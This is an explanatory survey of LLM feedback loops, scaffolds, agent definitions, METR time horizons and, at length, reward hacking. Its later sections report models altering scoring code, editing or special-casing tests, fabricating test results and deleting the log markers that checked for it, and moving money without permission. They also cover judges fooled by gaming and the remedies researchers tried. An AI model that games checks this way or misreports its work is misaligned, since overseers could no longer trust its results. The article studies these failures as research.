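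### The same loop for every model

*Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the weakest model overtook the other models even though they used the same feedback loop. The models translated 50 files from C into Rust, a programming language that prevents many of C's memory errors. Thirty of the files were private automotive code that the models are unlikely to have seen in training.

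The scaffold first compiled each translation and returned any error messages to the model. Once the program compiled, the scaffold ran the C and Rust versions on many random inputs and reported any difference in behaviour. The model had up to five attempts to produce a translation with no errors or differences. Weiss and colleagues repeated the whole process 20 times for each file.

Without feedback, Microsoft's open model Phi-4 was clearly the worst of three models. GPT-4o mini's success rate was about 50% higher, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was also well ahead. With feedback, GPT-4o mini's advantage in a single run shrank to 13%. When each model had between 4 and 11 runs per file and only one had to succeed, Phi-4 was the best of the three. Phi-4 stopped improving after about ten runs, while the other two continued to solve more files. After 20 runs, GPT-3.5 Turbo had solved the most, with 44 of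 the 50 files.

Phi-4's lead is evidence that a loop can change the ranking of models, but the result is narrow. Each file accounts for 2 percentage points, so a small lead may come from one or two files. Phi-4 was compared with an old model and a small one, not with the frontier models of 2025. Repeated runs were useful only because the scaffold could automatically identify a good translation. The same checks supplied the feedback and determined the grade, and random testing can miss differences in behaviour.

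The first round of feedback produced most of the improvement. With five runs per file, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 69% without feedback to 78% with one round and only 79% with four. Compilation errors caused many of the early failures, and most of them disappeared after the first round. A new run was often a better use of further tokens than more repairs, which fits the finding by Olausson and colleagues that varied starting programs matter more than repeated repairs.

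Feedback helped the reasoning models o3-mini and GPT-5 mini about as much as it helped GPT-4o mini. The reasoning models used more tokens on the first attempt but succeeded more often, so they needed fewer repairs. By the last round, GPT-4o mini had used the most tokens of the three. A model that uses fewer tokens on the first attempt can therefore use more over the whole loop.

### Do stronger models need less scaffolding?

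If scaffolds help weak models more, giving every model the same scaffold should narrow the gap between them, as it did in the Rust study. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) looked for this pattern in coding results that the company Ramp published for 13 models. Ramp ran each model in its developer's scaffold and in a generic one whose only tool was a command line.

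| Model | Intelligence index | Own scaffold | Generic scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% |

These six models had the largest and smallest losses. Across all 13, models with a higher score on Artificial Analysis's intelligence index tended to lose less in the generic scaffold. The index accounted for about 30% of the variation in losses (p = 0.051). With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to 0.85. micjm also noticed the pattern in Ramp's chart before testing it on the same data, so the evidence is weaker than it would normally be at that p-value.

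Terra and Muse Wonder have almost the same index, but one lost 9.8 points and the other 0.8. Two of the three models that lost the most were OpenAI's, so whether a developer trains its models for its own scaffold may matter as much as general ability. Both of Ramp's set-ups were loops, so the results do not show how a strong model would do in a single call.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *When Agents Fail*. They combined four models with four general-purpose scaffolds on up to six benchmarks and, with some extra settings, collected 52,168 runs. OpenCode did best on average, but the best scaffold varied with the model and the benchmark. Using more tokens did not reliably improve results.

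They also measured how often a run finished normally and left a result that the grader could read, whether or not it was correct. To find out whether a particular model suits a particular scaffold, they subtracted the averages for each:

$$\Delta_{m,h} = v_{m,h} - v_{m,\cdot} - v_{\cdot,h} + v_{\cdot,\cdot}$$

Here $v_{m,h}$ is the completion rate of model *m* in scaffold *h*, and a dot stands for an average over all models or scaffolds. Suppose model A completes 90% of its runs in scaffold X and 80% in Y, while model B completes 70% in X and 80% in Y. Both scaffolds average 80%, so they look equally good. But for A in X, the formula gives 90 − 85 − 80 + 80 = 5, so A does 5 points better there than expected from the averages. In the real data, the values from this formula changed sign from one benchmark to another.

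Putting two models in "the same loop" may not be a fair test, because the choice of loop may favour one of them. A fairer test would try several scaffolds, or tune one for each model with equal effort. The study does not show whether the strongest models need less scaffolding, since it tested only DeepSeek V4 Flash, MiniMax M3, Kimi K2.7 and Qwen3.6-35B in more than one scaffold, and ran GPT-5.5 only in Codex.

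The two findings are compatible. The average benefit of a special scaffold may shrink as models improve, while particular pairings of model and scaffold still work unusually well or badly. Guo and colleagues describe one possible cause, which is that developers increasingly train planning, tool use and error recovery into the model. A scaffold would then have less need to prompt these steps, but it would still be needed to run the model's programs.

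### Which claim each study supports

The table shows how the weaker model, or the more elaborate method, did in each comparison. It leaves out the work by micjm and by Zhang and colleagues, which compared scaffolds with each other.

| Study | Against a strong model called once | Against a strong model in the same loop | At equal or lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Behind: 82.9% to 87.2% | Not tested | Not tested |
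| Kapoor and colleagues | Behind | Behind GPT-4 with simple retries | Simple retries matched elaborate agents for less money |
| Olausson and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | Repair beat fresh attempts by the same model in some settings |
| Tran and Kiela | Not tested | Not tested | One call matched or beat several agents using the same model, except at the smallest budget |
| Liu | Not tested | Not tested | Weak worker with a strong manager level with the strong agent, and probably cheaper |
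| Weiss and colleagues | Ahead with four or more runs | Ahead with 4 to 11 runs | Not tested |
| Gao and colleagues (GVS5H) | Roughly level | Not tested | Cheaper in money at the prices tested |

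## When a loop becomes an agent

In the GVS5H loop, ordinary code sends each new program to the tests and each test result to the manager. In a coding agent such as Claude Code, the model chooses whether to open a file, run a test, try another approach or stop. Most people who call a system an agent mean that the model makes choices like these, but there is no agreed line between agents and other loops.

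### From workflow to agent

Five questions help to place a system between a simple loop and an agent: who chooses the next step, which tools the model can call, what its actions change, how long it runs, and who sets the intermediate goals.

| System | Next step | Tools the model can call | What its actions change | Length of a run | Subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leap-year loop | Fixed by code | None | Nothing outside the loop | A set number of rounds | None |
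| GVS5H | Order fixed by code, tasks chosen by the model | None | Nothing outside its folder | Up to ten rounds | Set by the model |
| Question-answering agent | Chosen by the model | Search | Nothing, since it only reads | A few steps | Set by the model |
| Coding agent | Chosen by the model | A command line | Files, and other systems if it has network access | Minutes to many hours | Set by the model, sometimes with a person's approval |

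A model with more freedom doesn't always have more effect on the world. A research agent can choose all its own searches without changing anything, whereas a model that only answers yes or no to each refund request in a fixed procedure determines whether customers get their money back.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses the first question to separate workflows from agents. In a workflow, code written in advance directs the models and tools, while in an agent, the models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Majority voting and Self-Refine are workflows by this definition. Anthropic also classifies a system as a workflow if one model splits up a task and hands the pieces to workers, so GVS5H is probably a workflow too, even though its manager sets the subgoals.

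Guo and colleagues use a broader definition, which builds on work from before language models. They define an agent as any system that pursues a goal by observing its environment, keeping track of its state, deciding, acting and adapting to the results. This excludes single calls and fixed scripts. It could include the leap-year loop, which adapts to a failed test, though Anthropic would call that loop a workflow.

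Some of Anthropic's customers use "agent" only for systems that work independently for long periods, while others apply it to fixed workflows. The programmer Simon Willison complains in *Building effective agents*, his note on Anthropic's article, that most people who use the term assume everyone shares their definition. A claim that "agents" beat single model calls may therefore refer to a voting scheme or to a program with access to a company's servers. Here, an agent is a system in which the model itself chooses the next action, receives the result and continues towards a goal.

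The code for such a system can be as short as the code for the leap-year loop:

```
history = [task]
for step in 1 .. max_steps:
    reply = model(history)
    if reply.tool_call is None:
        return reply.text              # the model chose to stop
    result = run(reply.tool_call)      # the model chose the action
    history += [reply, result]
return "step limit reached"
```

The leap-year loop always ran the tests next, but here the model's reply determines what runs. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool calls. The step limit remains in ordinary code, as Anthropic recommends, so the loop ends even if the model keeps calling tools.

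### Thought, action and observation

Yao, Zhao and colleagues set out an early version of this loop in *ReAct* (2022). The model writes a thought, which only adds text to its context, and then an action in a set format. The scaffold then stops the model, carries out the action and adds the real result to the context as an observation. Without that stop, the model might make up the result and carry on.

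Suppose the question is how old the architect of the Sydney Opera House was when it opened, and the model can search an encyclopedia:

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need the architect and the opening date. | Search "architect of the Sydney Opera House" | No such page. Similar title: Sydney Opera House. |
| 2 | The building's page should have both. | Search "Sydney Opera House" | Architect: Jørn Utzon. Opening: 20 October 1973. |
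| 3 | Now I need his date of birth. | Search "Jørn Utzon" | Danish architect, born 9 April 1918. |
| 4 | He turned 55 in April 1973. | Finish with "55" | |

Nobody wrote this sequence in advance. The model runs the second search because the first failed, and in the third it uses a name it found in the second.

The thoughts were most useful in tasks with many actions. On the household tasks in ALFWorld, ReAct's best prompt succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 45% for the best prompt without thoughts. On HotPotQA, ReAct scored 27.4%, slightly below the 29.4% for reasoning without searches. The model sometimes got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions.

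### From AutoGPT to a command line

AutoGPT, an open-source program released in March 2023, applied the same idea to almost any goal. The user typed in a few goals, and GPT-4 wrote a plan, chose commands such as a web search or a file edit, and continued from the results. AutoGPT became very popular within weeks, but users found that it often repeated research or added new subtasks without finishing the old ones.

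The likely reasons also apply to other loops. GPT-4's standard context window held only about 8,000 tokens, so a long run soon lost its early results. Mistakes built up because the model had little training in recovering from them. A goal such as "grow my business" also has no test to show when a step has gone wrong.

SWE-agent, which the team behind SWE-bench released in 2024, was built to repair software, a narrower job with clearer feedback. The team designed its tools to suit a language model. A file viewer showed 100 lines at a time, and the editor rejected changes that introduced syntax errors. GPT-4 Turbo solved 18% of SWE-bench Lite with these tools and 11% with an ordinary command line. Guo and colleagues credit SWE-agent with the first experimental evidence that interface design matters.

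Anthropic had a similar experience with its own SWE-bench agent and spent more time on the tools than on the overall prompt. The model made mistakes with relative file paths after moving to another folder. These mistakes stopped when the developers changed the tool to require full paths.

Newer models need less of this help. The SWE-agent team later released mini-SWE-agent, which has a core of about 100 lines of Python and a command line as its only tool. GPT-5.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified in a simple loop like this than in OpenAI's own Codex. A better scaffold can still help, as in *Agentic Harness Engineering*.

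### Training on whole runs

ReAct and AutoGPT used prompts to get the model to plan, use tools and recover from mistakes. Developers now train models to do these things through reinforcement learning on complete runs. The model works on a task in a loop, a program scores the final result, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the choices it made in successful runs.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts to fix a bug and two pass the tests. With a score of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the average is 0.25. In GRPO and similar methods, each successful run counts as +0.75 and each failed one as −0.25, before any rescaling. Training raises the probability of what the model wrote in the successful runs and lowers it for the failed ones. Training usually leaves out the tool results, since the model did not write them.

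Suppose that in one of the successful runs the model edited the wrong file, saw a test fail, undid the edit and found the right file. Training makes the recovery more likely without anyone describing it in a prompt. It also rewards the wrong edit, because the score covers the whole run. Over many runs this effect should cancel out, since wrong edits are more common in runs that fail.

A current model may plan and check its work in a minimal scaffold because it practised doing so in thousands of loops during training. The contrast between a model and a loop therefore depends partly on how the model was trained.

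This kind of training works best where a program can score the result. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report, reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

Recovery matters most in long tasks. At 99% reliability per step and with no repairs, a task of 100 steps succeeds only about 37% of the time ($0.99^{100}$). If ε is the chance of an error at each step and the agent catches and repairs a share *c* of its errors, the chance of completing *n* steps becomes

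$$\left(1-\varepsilon(1-c)\right)^n$$

If an agent repairs nine errors in ten (*c* = 0.9), only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error, and the chance of success rises to $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%.

Checking can spoil good work, just as revising an answer can. If the agent wrongly undoes one good step in a thousand, its chance of success falls from 90% to 82%. If it undoes one in a hundred, the chance falls to 33%, which is worse than not checking. Some errors, such as deleting the only copy of a file, cannot be undone.

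The formula treats every step as equally risky and independent of the others. Measurements of real agents show a different pattern.

### How long a task agents can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. The horizon describes task difficulty, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

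For most tasks, METR pays people to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent six times per task, checks for gamed results and fits a curve to the successes and failures. The curve has the form

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^b}$$

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The horizons have grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, had forecast that the best model at the end of the year would have a horizon of 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours.

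METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in its November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that the best models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months.

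Agents are reliable only on tasks much shorter than the longest they can complete. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* quotes METR's figures for the best public models in early 2026, which succeeded 50% of the time on tasks that take people about 12 hours and 80% of the time on tasks that take 1.5 hours. If agents failed at a constant rate per hour of human work, a 50% horizon of 12 hours would imply an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours. The real figure is much lower because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. GPT-5, with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and never solved another third.

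The exact horizons are uncertain, especially for the best models. The suite METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, but only 31 took people eight hours or more, and METR called estimates above 16 hours on it unreliable. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs initially scored as successes.

The human completion times are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that if these times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more certain than any single horizon.

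Equal steps on the time scale also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined results from 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Agents are also weaker at tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports.

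### Task lengths inside AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an "automated research intern". The system can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Udinmwen's later *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models.

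Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of real tasks that agents can handle. An extrapolation of METR's results put the 80% horizon of the best models at 26.7 hours in September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which would make those figures about 12 and 9 minutes.

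The gap is striking, but the 26.7 hours came from a general index of AI capability, not from METR's own tests. METR's tasks are also self-contained and have clear success criteria, while real work often depends on earlier conversations and knowledge of the project. Some real requests may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If more than a fifth of requests of every length were impossible, no agent could reach 80% success at any length. METR's horizons are best read as a guide to well-specified technical work, so companies that want to know how an agent will do on their own tasks have to test it on them.

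### When a loop stalls

An agent can also run for a long time without making progress. *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (Armin Catovic, writing as armincat, 2026) describes a trial at Funnel, a company whose agent answers questions about business data. Funnel randomly assigned new tasks to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, or Claude Opus 4.8.

GLM was faster per call, averaging 7.8 seconds compared with 18.1 for Opus. But it made an average of 19 tool calls per task, compared with 11 for Opus, and took 14% longer overall. In two runs, it sent the same successful database query 113 and 254 times.

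In one case, GLM kept repeating a query to get more data from a tool that showed only a 20-row preview. The query worked every time, so GLM got no error message, but it never got the missing rows. Each repeat added another copy of the query to the history, which may have made another repeat more likely.

A scaffold can catch this by comparing each call and its result with earlier ones. It shouldn't block every repeat, because an agent may need to check whether a long job has finished or rerun a test after changing the code. A safer rule would warn the model after several identical results and stop the run if the repeats continue. Catovic recommends detecting repeated calls and limiting the budget for each run.

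A note in the tool's output that it shows only 20 rows, with instructions for getting the rest, could also prevent the problem. Other instructions in Funnel's scaffold referred to tables and fields that did not exist. Opus worked around most of these faults, and they became obvious only when a different model ran in the same scaffold.

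## How loops learn to game their feedback

A loop can raise its score without doing the task any better, which is called reward hacking. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a loop for improving a judge, a model that rated codebases from 1 to 5. A second model rewrote the judge's instructions, and the loop kept the version whose ratings came closest to a set of reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without any ratings, and the scaffold filled each gap with a default 3. Those 3s were closer on average to the reference ratings than the judge's real ratings had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points and the loop kept the broken instructions.

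The loop kept whatever scored best, whether because the work was better or because the scoring was flawed. No weights changed, and neither model had to intend the result. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) argues that the same thing can happen when a developer trains a model, selects among its outputs or rewrites its prompt. In one case, a new prompt copied a judge's preferred vocabulary. The judge then approved 80.0% of explanations, up from 23.1%, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before.

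### Choosing the best of many with a flawed judge

A judge's random mistakes can lead a loop to choose a worse attempt, just as noisy scores let an evolutionary search keep useless changes. If the mistakes vary as much as the true quality does, the quality of the top-scoring attempt still rises with more attempts, but only about half as much as its score.

A consistent flaw can do more damage. Imagine a model that writes three kinds of answer:

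| Kind of answer | How often | Judge's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79% | 5 | 5 |
| Good | 20% | 9 | 9 |
| Worthless, but fools the judge | 1% | 10 | 0 |

The judge is right about 99% of the answers. But if the scaffold draws *n* answers and submits the one with the highest score, a worthless answer wins whenever there is one among them. The submitted answer has a quality of 5 if all *n* are ordinary, and 9 if at least one is good and none is worthless. The average true quality is therefore

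$$5 \times 0.79^n + 9 \times (0.99^n - 0.79^n)$$

| Attempts | Chance that a worthless answer wins | Average judge's score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 5% | 7.8 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 10% | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| 20 | 18% | 9.1 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 63% | 9.6 | 3.3 |

Quality peaks at ten attempts. By 100 attempts it is well below the quality of a single attempt, even though the judge's score has risen throughout. With the pass-or-fail checkers discussed earlier, accuracy levelled off rather than falling, because a wrong answer could tie with a right one but not outrank it.

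*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a broad class of selection methods produces this rise and fall, and gives a way to find the best setting. But not every flawed judge causes it. Wahi points out that a judge that gives every answer one point too many still ranks them correctly, so selecting by its scores does no harm.

### Refining an answer and refining a plan

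Selecting among finished answers can only pick a worthless one if the model has produced it by chance. A loop that puts scores or error messages into the next prompt can steer later attempts towards a flaw in the check. In-context reward hacking is reward hacking that develops through the text the model reads, while its weights stay fixed.

Pan, Jones, Jagadeesan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, distinguish two ways a model in a loop can game its feedback. One is refining outputs, in which the model keeps revising an output to raise its score. In their experiment, a model rewrote tweets to attract more engagement from simulated readers, and the tweets became more toxic as engagement rose. The feedback measured engagement but not toxicity.

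The other route is refining the plan of action. For example, an agent might have to pay an invoice from an account with too little money. The payment fails, so the agent moves money from another account without permission and tries again. Here the feedback is only an error message. Each failure leads the agent to try another plan, and some of the remaining plans break rules that nobody wrote into the task.

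### Essays that only the judge liked

The tweets became worse in a way the feedback did not measure. A separate study, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), tested whether a judge's scores can also diverge from the judge's own criteria.

The experiment started with 23 college application essays written by people. One model played both author and judge. The judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail and style, gave an overall score and suggested changes. The author then rewrote the essay, and this cycle ran for five rounds. Human graders scored the essays by the same criteria, with three graders per essay, and no grader saw more than one version of the same essay.

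When GPT-3.5 both rewrote and judged the essays, the judge and the human graders gave the original versions similar scores. The judge then rated the rewritten essays much higher than the human graders did, and in the last round the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. A copy of the judge that was given each essay without the earlier conversation produced scores close to the human ones, so the inflation came from the loop and not simply from using a model as the judge.

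Sharing context made a large difference. Pan and colleagues let the author and judge each see either one or three earlier rounds. When both saw the same number, the judge's scores diverged from human scores, more so with three rounds than with one. When one role saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant, even though one role had more context than when both saw one. The researchers suspect that a model reading the same text in both roles misreads the criteria in the same way. With only 23 essays per setting, the study could have missed a smaller gap.

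GPT-4's scores were also too high, but the human ratings rose in the later rounds. With GPT-3.5, grammar and punctuation was the only criterion on which both the judge and the human graders saw continued improvement.

### Reflecting on a low score

*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) used tasks in which a model can score well only by gaming them. In one, the model has a checklist of research tasks that it has not completed, and it scores well only if it edits the checklist to make them look complete. After a low score, the model reflected and tried again, much as in Reflexion, with its earlier attempts and reflections still in context.

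GPT-4o mini edited the checklist in this way in 2% of runs with reflection, but never in 10,000 single attempts. Extra attempts alone are unlikely to explain the difference. If the true rate for single attempts were 3 in 10,000, about the highest that fits the result, it would take 67 independent attempts to reach a 2% chance of such an edit. The same model's runs on the study's other tasks had only ten attempts.

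The other models were GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview. They gamed the checklist in few or none of their first attempts, but with reflection they did so in as many as 97% of runs. More capable models gamed it sooner and more often.

These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the tasks offered no honest way to succeed and the prompts pushed the models to score higher. Some models tried to do the unfinished research instead, although the instructions said it was too late. In the most extreme task, which required changing the code that calculated the reward, reflection alone never led to gaming.

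Training can build such behaviour into a model's weights. McKee-Reid and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini on its own high-scoring attempts at the easier tasks. In two of three repeats of the experiment, the model rewrote its reward code after training on attempts from reflection loops, but it never did so after training on single attempts. The experiment was small, and the behaviour was very rare.

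### Coding agents and their tests

A coding agent that can edit files can often change the tests as well as the program. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes runs in which OpenAI's o3 altered scoring code or found the answer the grader had already calculated. METR detected this in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and o3 did it in every run of one of those tasks. On RE-Bench, the model could see the whole scoring function, which may have given it the idea and made the scoring easier to bypass. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder and ran in a different scaffold.

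Misunderstanding the task does not explain all of this. After o3 produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. People who attempted METR's tasks were paid more for higher scores, but METR knows of only one comparable case among them.

In 80% of runs on another task, o3's first response included a plan to game the scoring. The loop could not have taught o3 this trick, because o3 had not yet received any feedback. According to METR, o3 learned during training that such methods bring high rewards. A loop can lead a model to discover a flaw in the scoring, but it can also give the model a chance to use a habit it already has.

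Loops that search over agents have the same problem. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, where coding agents edit their own code, some agents claimed to have run tests and made up the results. The researchers then scored agents on how well they avoided this, using a check that looked for markers in the logs. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, without solving the problem.

It can be hard to tell gaming from an honest mistake. To separate the two, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, changed the tests in LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified so that they contradicted the task descriptions. For example, the description might imply that a function should return 2, while the test passes only if it returns 3. They told models to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so any pass meant the model had broken the rules.

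GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks that had one value changed, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks altered in the same way. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test, made every comparison come out equal or returned different results when called twice. Claude models mostly edited tests, while OpenAI models used a wider range of methods.

The feedback loop itself had a modest effect. Averaged over the models, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the cheating rate on one version of the SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38% and the pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%.

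Protecting the tests does not remove the pressure to satisfy them. *COBALT* (2026) gave models incorrect tests that they could not edit, and even the latest models often changed correct programs to fit the wrong tests. *SpecBench* (2026) studies much larger programs, of up to 110,000 lines. There the agents did not tamper with anything, but they built features in isolation, and such a program can pass the tests the agent sees without working as a whole. This may reflect poor design more than any attempt to cheat.

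### How often current models do it

METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in its standard scaffold. The model's estimated 50% time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a very wide margin of error. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability.

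The newest measurements vary widely between model generations. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, used model judges to review runs that had passed a benchmark. They confirmed reward hacking only if a run showed a specific trick, evidence of intent and a connection to the grade. On SWE-Bench Pro, another set of real software tasks, they found:

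| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with confirmed reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Most of the decline came from models no longer looking up the published fix in a project's version history. The table covers only passed tasks, so if a model stops copying and then fails a task, that task is left out of the model's rate. This explains little of the fall for Claude, because Fable 5's rate was still 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed.

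The fall may not be due to better training. The runs differed in whether the agent could reach the version history or the internet, and Luo and colleagues did not correct for this. Before the newer models came out, METR also cautioned that a sharp drop in visible misbehaviour could mean that models had learned to avoid detection.

Models may search for leaked answers even when there are none to find. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 and eight models from Chinese developers on 20 hard software tasks, in an environment with no internet access and no trace of the later fixes. Nearly every model still searched for an existing fix, usually after a legitimate attempt had stalled, and the searches often spread from the project's history to the rest of the machine. Gui considers this a shortcut learned in training environments that leaked their answers. The evidence fits that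 explanation, but the study did not vary the training to test it. The study also defined gaming broadly enough to include listing installed packages, which an engineer might do for legitimate reasons.

AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found attempts to cheat in all five models it analysed on cybersecurity tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no consistent link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated. When asked afterwards, models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, so asking a model whether it cheated is a poor test.

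The behaviour also appears outside tests. The research group Transluce studied real coding sessions and found that agents often overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained severe cases (cited in Rogero, 2026, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*).

### Which remedies work

*ImpossibleBench* provides the most direct comparison of remedies. The short problems come from LiveCodeBench and the software tasks from SWE-bench:

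| Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions, software tasks | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions, software tasks | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to report a faulty task, software tasks | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to report a faulty task, software tasks | o3 | 49% | 12% |
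| No repeated submissions, software tasks | Average | 38% | 33% |

Letting a model report that a task is impossible was one of the most effective changes. The model could end the run by asking for human help. Performance on the original tasks fell only slightly, but the option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

The wording of instructions matters more than their firmness. METR added "Please do not cheat" to the prompt for the task that o3 had planned to game in 80% of runs, and the rate stayed at 80%. When METR asked o3 to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended, the rate was 95%, though with 20 runs per prompt the difference could be chance. On the short problems in *ImpossibleBench*, o3's cheating fell from over 85% to 33% with stricter instructions that told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. METR's prompts may have failed because they ruled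 out cheating without offering an alternative, but the tasks were also very different.

Allowing fewer rounds helps a little. In the table, removing repeated submissions lowered cheating by 5 points, but it also lowered honest success by 3 points. In the worked example, stopping at ten attempts gives the best result, but a developer would have to check the true quality of some answers to find that number.

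In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost zero. It also lowered scores on the original tasks, since the agent lost useful feedback. Making the tests read-only restored most of that performance and stopped agents from editing them, but an agent could still write code for a specific test. Many coding benchmarks compromise by splitting the tests into public and hidden sets. Wahi does this for prompts, and the scaffold raises a warning if the score improves on the visible cases but not on the hidden ones.

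A separate judge can catch some of what tests miss. According to *SpecBench*, an earlier benchmark called EvilGenie found that model judges detected gaming better than hidden tests did. The essay study suggests that the judge should not share the author's context. But judges are unreliable on complicated work. In *ImpossibleBench*, Claude models caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% on software tasks. One judge accepted a change that contradicted the task because the agent had described it as "backward compatibility".

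Wahi therefore gives mechanical checks the final decision, so a model judge cannot approve a change that the checks reject. Using a judge's verdicts to punish gaming during training may also teach the model to hide its gaming rather than stop. METR suggests using the judge to find flaws in the scoring and then fixing those flaws.

A repair can seem complete when it isn't, because an agent may have several ways to reach the same answer. On one SWE-Bench Pro task, Luo and colleagues blocked access to a later fix in the version history. The original trick no longer worked, but a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere, and the agent read it in one of seven new attempts. After the researchers removed the copy, the agent didn't reach the protected material in any new attempt, and it solved the task legitimately in one.

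Properly closing a loophole can also show that earlier passes overstated what the models could do. On a task that involved reconstructing a robot's design, three models had passed by downloading an existing description. After the researchers blocked internet access, each model made three new attempts, and only one of the nine attempts passed.

Wahi reports a similar case in which agents scored 100% by reading stored answers, when their real success rate was 68%. Wahi now runs agents in an environment without those answers and plants a few test cases that agents can't pass without cheating, so a perfect score shows that something has gone wrong.

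## Testing for dangerous capabilities when loops add ability

Developers and government institutes run dangerous-capability evaluations to find out whether a model could, for example, break into computer networks or help someone make a weapon. Testing a model with too little help makes it look less capable than it is, which is a serious problem when the test is meant to show whether the model is safe to release.

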